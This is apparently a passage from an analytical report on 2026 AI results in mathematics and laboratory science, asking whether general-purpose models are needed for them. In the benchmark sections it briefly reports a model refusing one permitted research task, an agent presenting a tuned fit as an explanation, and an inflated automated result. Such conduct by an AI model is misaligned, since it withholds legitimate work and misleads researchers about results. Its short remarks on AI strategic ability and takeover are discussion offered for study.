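A strong general-purpose model with access to the checker was enough, and AlphaProof could not make up for a weaker one. The complete system was still two to five times cheaper on two of the problems. On one of these, Gemini did the high-level planning by breaking the problem into smaller claims, which AlphaProof then proved. When AlphaProof failed to prove one claim, Gemini divided it further.

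The comparison was somewhat unfair to AlphaProof. It had about 64 TPU-hours per problem and did not train on variants of each problem, which had been essential at the Olympiad. The largest budget in the 2025 tests was nearly 200 times as large. With longer training, AlphaProof might have solved some of the nine, though Tsoukalas and colleagues did not try this.

People were still needed because Lean can confirm a proof but not that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. The system found proofs for two Erdős problems whose wording left it unclear which kind of "density" Erdős meant. After people corrected the statements, it solved the corrected versions too. It also solved a version of a problem posed by the mathematician Ben Green, who then clarified that he had meant a harder version. According to Aarhus University, its mathematician Gergely Bérczi picked suitable problems,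 validated solutions and helped turn the Lean proofs into readable ones.

In January 2026, specialised provers still had a large lead on contest problems. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) listed ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 as solving 581 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of past Putnam problems in Lean, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 as solving 28. However, GPT-5 had only ten tool calls per problem, while Seed-Prover had days of computing.

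A specialised system can also add a lot to a general one. In *AIProver*, Ganesh (2026) trained a model to translate research-level theorems and proofs into Lean. Its translations were faithful to the originals 36.7% of the time, compared with 41.9% for Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code. The specialised prover Aristotle scored lower than both. Claude Code's rate rose to 79.8% when it used AIProver as an add-on.

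On balance, these results are evidence against the view that narrow provers can keep up with general-purpose models on their own. General-purpose models also produced the year's best-known mathematical results, including those on the unit-distance problem and the Navier–Stokes equations. A laboratory that wants to prove theorems now has good reason to start from a general model and add Lean.

These results are much weaker evidence on whether research mathematics requires general competence. Proving a theorem as hard as Fermat's Last Theorem would have counted against Gillen and Barnett's argument, and AlphaProof came nowhere near that level. But it was a small network, and no developer is known to have trained a pure prover on the scale of the leading general models. Hubert and colleagues identify a more basic obstacle: contest problems use a fixed library of concepts, while research mathematicians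 keep inventing new ones. Lean can check a proof that uses a new concept, but not whether the concept was worth inventing. A narrow prover would need some other way to learn that, or a mathematician to make the judgment.

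## General-purpose models that solved open mathematical problems

Between May and November 2026, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Unlike AlphaProof, these models can also read papers, write software and discuss contract law, and some can hack into computer systems. Their success therefore can't show that a narrow system is able to do such work. Whether it shows that research mathematics at this level requires a general system depends on why the models succeeded and how much of the work people did.

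### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 gives about 8*n* pairs. Using 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 instead of 65 = 5 × 13 gives such a point 32 neighbours at the chosen distance, and the grid about 16*n* pairs.

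Each additional prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours, but it also lengthens the distance, so the grid must be much larger to contain it. Erdős's arrangement therefore gives only about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant, and the exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, meaning that for any fixed δ above 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1 + δ) once *n* is large enough.

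OpenAI (2026) announced the disproof on 20 May in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*. Researchers had tested an internal model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and it found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of *n*. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies.

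The construction generalises Erdős's grid. Mathematicians can describe that grid with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1 and each number marks the point (*a*, *b*). The model replaced them with richer number systems, roughly as follows:

1. Take a number system in which every number has *f* coordinates, each of them a complex number. The Gaussian integers have *f* = 1, and the proof lets *f* grow without limit.
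2. Find numbers whose size is exactly 1 in all *f* coordinates. Erdős needed ever larger primes to get more directions. The new proof keeps a fixed set of primes, which break into more factors as *f* grows, and different combinations of the factors give different numbers of size 1.
3. Take all the numbers in a bounded region. Many pairs of them differ by one of the numbers from step 2.
4. Keep one coordinate of each number and discard the rest. A complex coordinate is a point in the plane, and the pairs from step 3 end up exactly 1 apart.

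This gives at most *A*^*f* points and at least roughly *B*^*f* pairs, where *A* and *B* are constants and *B* is larger. The number of pairs is therefore at least the number of points raised to the power log *B* / log *A*, which is above 1 and does not depend on *f*. Letting *f* grow was new to this problem, but number theorists already knew that suitable number systems exist.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Their version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, later raised the exponent to 1.014114. Senger (2026) points out in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that this is still below the best upper bound, 4/3. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the proof that runs to 14,831 lines and takes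 two earlier theorems as given.

With the smaller exponent, *n*^(1 + δ) exceeds even the 2*n* of a plain square grid only when *n* has more than 10^36 digits. If a program had scored actual sets of points by counting their pairs at unit distance, the scores would not have shown that this direction was promising. AlphaEvolve often relies on that kind of score, and it did well where the score was informative. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of 67 problems and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The unit-distance problem required an argument about infinitely many arrangements at once.

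### What mathematicians made of the disproof

Noga Alon called the result an outstanding achievement and thought it fair to say that every mathematician in the field had considered the problem. On this problem, then, the model did better than the best human experts, and it needed little help. Alon and colleagues write that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation.

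Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, was impressed, though a little less so after seeing the construction. He thought people had missed it because a mathematician would have had to meet four unlikely conditions: spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, think other number systems worth exploring at length, and know enough number theory to see that existing theorems would complete the disproof. The model met all four, and Bloom attributed its success to superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. He also thought the disproof taught mathematicians less about geometry than a proof of the conjecture would have.

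Timothy Gowers at first misunderstood the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

Gowers also proposed a rough measure of difficulty. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof in time *t*, given a sequence of hints *k* bits long. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2^*k* possible sequences, so the difficulty is about 2^*k* + *t*. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit, or somewhat more because it was so surprising here. A second hint would be to generalise Erdős's grid, and a third to use a series of ever larger number systems. Gowers guessed that the full list was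 fairly short, and shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof for a closely related Erdős problem. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, without hesitation.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as air and water. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that a fluid can do this. A fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can form a vortex that spirals inward, stretches thin and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays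 finite.

The Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model that OpenAI called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran it as a large number of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. The group that solved the problem had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (words or fragments of words), out of 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion tokens for all the problems in the same effort.

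Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. That direction included at least six decisions:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen, OpenAI set the agents to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems.
2. It gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that smooth motion always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it.
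3. It added some "easier" problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the version with no outside force in about 50 hours.
4. The Euler result made Navier–Stokes look like the most promising target, so OpenAI moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
5. It replaced the model during the run with a version that had received more training.
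6. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The successful group had received such guidance.

Most of these are decisions a research director would make. The agents chose their own approaches to a question that people had set, which corresponds to level 3 on King's scale. People compared the prospects of whole problems and moved resources between them, the part of the work that looks most like strategy. The agents might have done this well too, but OpenAI has not reported a run in which they had to.

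Other mathematicians also contributed indirectly. Scientific American describes earlier work on the problem by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related questions with the help of Claude and Codex. They had solved the Euler problem with an outside force, and the rumours that prompted OpenAI's effort were about their work. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. The company considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

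By Gowers's measure, the rumour was a hint because it suggested that problems of this kind were within reach. The hint was small because OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and both possible answers for Navier–Stokes.

### The 3-SAT algorithm and the Riemann hypothesis

3-SAT asks whether a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above 0, and computer scientists used it to argue that many other problems are hard. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If the exponent were √*n*, it would be 100 for 10,000 variables.

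Anthropic attributes the result to "an internal research Claude model", and a Lean version confirms the result. The paper appeared on the website Hexagon before people fully understood the result. Its labels there describe the text as primarily AI-generated and human understanding as covering "some parts".

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some easily described ones, lie on a single line, which puts the tightest possible limit on how irregular the primes can be. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

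A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Alpöge supplied more direction than anyone did for the unit-distance result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he says that he had Claude work with him on combining two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof builds on Stepanov's argument for an easier analogue of the hypothesis. One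 ingredient of that argument has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude considered imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. To study the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, an idea that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an earlier, more modest result. A staff member asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed to solve it, but improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line.

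### Do the proofs need knowledge from many fields?

One explanation for these successes is that hard problems often need ideas from distant fields, and only a general model knows enough of them. The unit-distance result fits this explanation well because it used advanced number theory to answer a question about dots on a plane. Gowers listed the model's "encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics" among its main advantages. The Riemann proof is just as broad within number theory. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the proof draws on most of the field's work from the last 50 years.

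But all these ideas came from mathematics, and none of the known arguments relies on chemistry, law or psychology. A model could have all this breadth and still have almost no knowledge of people. If this explanation is right, a prover trained on the whole mathematical literature might do as well as a general model, and it would still lack strategic awareness.

The model might not need to contain the knowledge itself, since OpenAI's agents could look things up in their stored copy of the internet. Looking things up requires the ability to read ordinary mathematical prose, which AlphaProof never used when it searched for proofs.

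### Do they need general reasoning?

Another explanation is that general models have reasoning skills that work on any subject, such as judging which approach is promising, dividing a large problem and abandoning a dead end. They might learn some of these skills from programming or from long tasks with tools and apply them to mathematics. In the experiments with AlphaProof Nexus, for example, Gemini broke a problem into smaller claims for AlphaProof to prove. The Navier–Stokes agents also had to share work among thousands, though they were all on the same side.

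This explanation is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to separate science from strategy, because the same skills would presumably help with both. It has the least direct support. OpenAI stated that the unit-distance model was not trained *specifically* for mathematics, but the model could still have had a great deal of mathematical training. Mathematics is an obvious choice for reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. If the models learned mathematics mainly by practising it, general reasoning from other subjects may have contributed little.

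The unit-distance proof does not clearly show unusual judgement either. Bloom and Gowers both stressed the model's extensive knowledge and its ability to explore patiently. Gowers considered whether AI searches possible ideas less efficiently than people do, but saw no obvious sign of that in the model's written reasoning. The Riemann proof, as Alpöge describes it, sounds more like the result of insight, although a skilled number theorist had led Claude to the right place to look.

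### Or did general models simply get more resources?

Developers can sell general models to customers in every industry, so they can spend far more on training them than any company would spend on training a theorem prover. AlphaProof, a theorem prover, was a small network compared with these general models.

The tests of AlphaProof Nexus give some support to this explanation, because a smaller Gemini model failed on all nine Erdős problems that a stronger one solved. Both are general-purpose models, so generality alone was not enough to solve them. The two models also belong to different generations, so better training methods could account for part of the gap, as well as size.

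Computing power during the search also matters, but it can't fully explain the results. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, of which the Navier–Stokes share comes to about $6.5 million. But the Euler result needed only about 100 agents.

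Gowers's measure may explain why adding agents helps less than one might expect. Ten thousand agents that each blindly tried a different set of hints would cover only about 13 bits, because 2^13 is 8,192. A thousand times as many agents would add only about ten bits. Real agents share partial results and don't search blindly, but this takes knowledge and judgement, which they acquire mostly in training. The resources explanation is therefore more plausible if the resources were spent on training rather than on running more agents.

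### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would be to train a model on mathematics alone, with as much computing power and care as a leading general model. It would train on every mathematics paper and textbook, learn Lean, and practise on millions of problems, but see no business news, novels or office emails. If it matched the general models on new open problems, knowledge and skills from outside mathematics would be unnecessary for solving them. If it fell well short, general reasoning would become a much stronger explanation for the general models' success.

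A second experiment would test whether breadth within mathematics matters. Researchers could train a model without algebraic number theory and see whether it still found the unit-distance construction. If it failed at first but succeeded after reading a textbook on the subject, it had lacked the necessary knowledge. If it still failed, it presumably lacked the skill to use what it had read.

Giving hints to a specialised prover would also help. Researchers could state Gowers's hints in Lean as intermediate claims and have AlphaProof fill in the rest, first with its original amount of computing power and then with a hundred times more. Success with the original amount would mean that missing ideas had been the obstacle, while success only with the larger amount would suggest that the obstacle was computing power. OpenAI has already measured how often its models solve the unit-distance problem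 with different amounts of computing power. The same measurement for a pure prover would be more informative, provided that the prover's training data did not contain the published solution.

Developers are unlikely to run the first experiment, because a mathematics-only model that cost as much as a leading general one would have few customers. The lack of strong narrow provers may therefore persist even if they are possible.

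### Why success does not prove that generality is necessary

The results of 2026 show that general models are sufficient for some very hard mathematics, at least with occasional expert guidance. They are poor evidence that such work requires a general model, because nobody has tried a narrow system with comparable resources. Humans, who also have general abilities, were once the only ones who could do arithmetic, play chess or prove hard theorems, and narrow machines later surpassed them at the first two.

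On present evidence, broad mathematical knowledge and heavy training could explain the results without much help from skills learned outside mathematics. A narrow system at this level is therefore plausible, but no one has demonstrated one. Gillen and Barnett, who counted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as large-scale science, can fairly reply that every AI system to reach this level so far has been general.

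Ngo argued that humans took over the planet before they could prove the Riemann hypothesis, while AI might do these things in the opposite order. AI has now proved the hypothesis first, but this supports Ngo only weakly, because Alpöge guided the work and Claude may have strategic abilities that the task gave it no reason to use. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, took the proof as a warning, since the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including AI research. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Proofs alone can't show which view is right.

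## Laboratory agents that design and run experiments

Computers can check mathematical proofs, but biologists and chemists have to run physical experiments, which cost money, can take weeks and often give ambiguous results. A system that chooses its own experiments must judge which ones are worth running, and Yudkowsky argued that this judgement is a form of planning.

A narrow machine was already choosing experiments in the 2000s. King describes Adam, a robot he helped build to study yeast genes. Adam's program stored rival hypotheses as statements in logic. It picked experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and adjusted the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Adam shows that a full cycle of hypothesis and experiment doesn't require a general system,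 though it isn't evidence that a narrow machine can outperform good biologists.

### How to value an experiment

A standard way to compare experiments is by their expected information gain, the average amount by which a result would reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits. For hypotheses with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

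Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0.

Suppose a drug kills cancer cells by blocking either protein A or protein B, and the two are equally likely. One test points to the right protein 90% of the time. After either result, the protein it points to has a probability of 0.9, so the remaining entropy is

−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

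and the expected gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A test that is right 60% of the time leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty and gains only 0.03. The better test therefore gives about 18 times as much information.

Cost can change the ranking. If the better test costs $5,000 and the weaker one $500, the better test still gives more information per dollar, at 0.11 bits per $1,000 against 0.06. The weaker test would be better value only if it cost less than about $270.

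Comparing single tests leads to poor choices when one step prepares for another. Suppose the laboratory has only two days, and the better test requires a day of growing special cells first. Growing the cells gives no information about the drug, so a system that looks one step ahead runs the weaker test on the first day. It faces the same choice on the second day and runs the weaker test again, for a total gain of about 0.06 bits. A system that looks two steps ahead grows the cells, runs the better test and gains 0.53 bits.

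The system that looks ahead is planning, but it only has to know about cells and tests. It also can't look far ahead, because the number of possibilities grows quickly. With ten experiments that each have two possible results, there are 200 combinations of a first experiment, its result and a second experiment. For five experiments in a row, there are 1.6 million.

Whoever uses the formula has to list the hypotheses and estimate how likely each result would be if each of them were true. If the drug works by blocking protein C but that hypothesis isn't on the list, the calculation will never lead them to look for it. They also have to decide which questions matter, because the formula gives a bit of information about a trivial question the same weight as a bit about a cure.

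Some laboratory software already uses this measure. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of tools for AI agents that design changes to genomes, suggests batches of experiments and ranks them by expected information gain. General-purpose models can also plan several experiments ahead. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), immunologists report that GPT-5 Pro turned their data into a decision tree of follow-up experiments, and that its suggestions held up in the laboratory.

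### Google's Co-Scientist

Language models began to direct laboratory work in 2023, with a system called Coscientist. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes it as a group of GPT-4 agents that organised chemistry experiments. According to King, it could search the internet and technical documentation, run code and control automated equipment.

Google's Co-Scientist is a different system with a similar name. It runs on Gemini and proposes hypotheses and experiments, but people carry the experiments out. A scientist enters a research goal in ordinary language. Some of the system's agents then suggest hypotheses, others criticise and improve them, and a tournament of simulated debates ranks the hypotheses.

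Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, used the system to search a list of 2,300 existing drugs for ones that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked suggestions to test, and three worked against leukaemia cells in the laboratory. That success rate is hard to interpret without a matching set of drugs that oncologists had picked alone. Co-Scientist's hypotheses did rank above experts' best guesses on a set of other biomedical problems, but the ranking came from Co-Scientist's own tournament.

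Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia before. Experts selected three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar in one line of leukaemia cells, compared with 180 nanomolar in the non-leukaemia cells used as a control. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed about five and ten times as much KIRA6 as the control cells, so the drug may suit only some forms of the disease.

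Other groups used Co-Scientist on different problems. For liver scarring, experts picked three of its top hypotheses, and *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three recommended types of drug reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue. Microbiologists asked how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, Co-Scientist's top hypothesis was that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses. The microbiologists had already discovered this but not published it, so they knew that the question had a good answer, which is a small hint in Gowers's sense.

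### Robin and the fixed script

Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses the results of the experiments it proposes. A user gives it the name of a disease, and the work then goes through five steps:

1. Robin searches the literature and proposes ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, with a laboratory test for each.
2. A language model compares the proposals in pairs, and Robin adopts the one that ranks highest.
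3. Robin proposes 30 drugs to try in that test and ranks them in a similar way.
4. People choose among the top drugs, run the test and upload the data.
5. An agent called Finch analyses the data, and Robin uses the results to suggest follow-up experiments and more drugs.

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the AI system Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed treating it by helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris. The researchers tested its top five candidates, and a compound called Y-27632 had the desired effect. Robin then suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells and proposed a second set of drugs, ten of which the researchers tested. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

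It is unclear how well ripasudil works, even in a dish. Finch calculated that treated cells took up 7.5 times as much material as untreated cells, but a human analysis put the figure at 1.75. The idea was also fairly close to existing research. Mao and Finnemann had shown in *Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity* (2021) that drugs of the same class restore debris clearance in retinal cells that have lost it. Robin also made a bolder suggestion, an experimental drug called KL001, which would act through the cells' daily rhythm.

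*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". This is somewhat overstated, because people chose the disease and replaced the material Robin had proposed for the cells to absorb with fluorescent beads that were easier to get. Experts also wrote Finch's instructions, and their comparisons of hypotheses helped shape the ranking model's instructions.

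According to the methods section of its paper, Robin started out as an agent that could decide which tool to use next. It almost always used the tools in the same order, so its developers rewrote it as a fixed script. The language models still had to come up with hypotheses, but no part of the system had to plan the whole project. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that both Robin and Co-Scientist mostly produced straightforward hypotheses about which drug might treat which disease. A less routine investigation might be harder to script.

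### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated the physical work as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that slow iteration holds back much of biology and that robots can speed it up. The companies wanted to lower the cost of cell-free synthesis, which makes protein with machinery extracted from cells instead of with living cells. GPT-5 designed the reaction mixtures, and Ginkgo's robots combined the ingredients and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each mixture produced. GPT-5 then interpreted the data and designed the next round.

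R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 reactions over six months with minimal human intervention. The cost of the ingredients fell to $422 per gram of protein. The previous record was $698, according to SynBioBeta. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* also reports 27% more protein per litre of the mixture. People had chosen the process, the protein and the measure of success, which corresponds to level 3 on King's scale, the same level as the A-Lab.

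The six months of research involved few successive decisions because the choices were made in large batches. *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40% in Autonomous Lab Collaboration* reports six rounds, so each had about 6,000 reactions, and the results of one round could change the next only five times.

The task also may not have required a general-purpose model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that the earliest mature self-driving laboratories treated discovery as black-box optimisation, a search for the settings that give the best measurement. Some laboratories do this with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses earlier results to choose the next experiment and requires no knowledge of language. A fair test of what GPT-5 contributed would run such a method with the same robots and number of reactions.

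### TasteVal: choosing experiments better than experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well models and human experts choose experiments. The eight tasks came from AI research, where an experiment usually means training a small model and measuring its performance. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single AI chip and reported the result. The human experts used the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill had little effect on the comparison.

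Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing within 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. They then measured how many hours of computing a model needed to match that score. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model 10, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the tasks, so the figure covers the other seven. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. These results make Opus 5.5 domain-superhuman at choosing experiments of this kind, at least by a modest margin.

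The result depends on a clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of this drop, and the human experts had the scoring function when they worked. But a model plausibly searches less efficiently when it first has to work out what counts as success.

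Even strong models lacked some good scientific habits. The people who made the best attempts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Models also invented little. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified had a component that was new to the literature, but the same was true of the human submissions, 72% of which combined existing methods.

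Extra thinking time may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made one version of Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, although the confidence interval included no improvement. This planning is useful, but it is about training runs.

TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a good problem. *TastyBench* calls that skill strategic taste and distinguishes it from tactical taste, which covers designing experiments and interpreting results. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing strategic taste, because models have to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

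### EurekaBench: prediction without explanation

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a more open-ended task. Its 26 problems come from six fields, including neuroscience and plasma physics. An agent receives a puzzling observation and a computational model of the system, and it can run experiments on the model. It has to find a mechanism that explains the observation and write it as a program that makes predictions.

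One score measures how accurate the predictions are. Another measures insight, using 306 questions that experts helped write, such as whether the mechanism explains why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. AI judges decide whether the submitted mechanism supports an answer and whether it violates basic assumptions of the field.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Problems with a violated assumption |
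|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The two agents predicted almost as well as the human mechanisms but explained much less. The comparison favours the humans, because their scores come from existing research, while each agent had four hours. Many of the insight questions also draw on that research. But the experts who reviewed some of the submissions thought the AI judges had been too generous.

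Those reviews show more clearly what went wrong. In a problem about a fusion reactor, Fable 5.1 noticed that a result might be an artefact of the simulation, but didn't run the simple test that could have settled it, even though few available experiments could be expected to reveal more. In a neuroscience problem, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between nerve cells until its model matched the data, then presented the fit as an explanation.

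The agents may have been pursuing the wrong goal. When Geng and colleagues showed Fable 5.1 the insight questions for two problems in advance, the contribution of insight to its overall score rose by 32.5 percentage points on one and 15.8 on the other. The questions also contained hints, so this doesn't prove that the agent could have explained more without seeing them. But it fits the TasteVal result that models do better when someone has defined success for them.

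### The case against autonomous AI scientists

In May 2026, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argued in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that agents of this type cannot do natural science on their own, and that more computing power and better tools will not be enough to change this. They accept that such agents are useful collaborators, and they exempt mathematics, where a proof assistant can check an argument within seconds.

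Bisht and colleagues' strongest objection is about problem selection. They warn of the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and treat everything else as unimportant. A system such as MatterGen can design a battery material for almost any property, but someone has to decide whether the field most needs better conductivity, greater stability or easier manufacturing. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while AI adoption reduced the range of topics by 4.63%. The systems described above are consistent with this objection, since people chose the disease or the process every time.

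Bisht and colleagues also argue that language models learn from published papers, which leave out failed experiments and much practical know-how. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in Co-Scientist. But a robotic laboratory can produce its own negative results, and the GPT-5 project recorded thousands of reactions whether or not they worked. Bisht and colleagues themselves mention a machine-learning model, trained partly on unpublished failed syntheses, that chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did. Because that model was narrow, the lack of published negative results is a reason to keep better records but doesn't show that chemistry needs a general strategist.

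Another objection is that training models to give answers people like makes their ideas too similar. In an experiment by Bisht and colleagues, 12 leading models tended to produce similar hypotheses. This could matter a great deal for rare discoveries that contradict accepted theory, such as the crystals with "impossible" symmetry that Dan Shechtman observed in 1982. It matters less for ordinary research. None of the TasteVal models invented anything, but the best of them outperformed experts who also hadn't.

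Finally, they complain that most benchmarks test single predictions and include no feedback from physical experiments. TasteVal and EurekaBench partly answer this complaint because both involve many rounds of experiments, though only on computers. EurekaBench supports the worry that accurate prediction can hide a lack of understanding, but TasteVal is evidence against the claim that progress requires a fundamental redesign, at least for choosing experiments. The compute multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 2.3 for Opus 5.5, even though both are large language models.

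Bisht and colleagues are right that nobody has yet demonstrated autonomous discovery in natural science, but their argument gives much weaker support to the prediction that language models will stay poor at the individual stages of research.

### Which stages need broad planning

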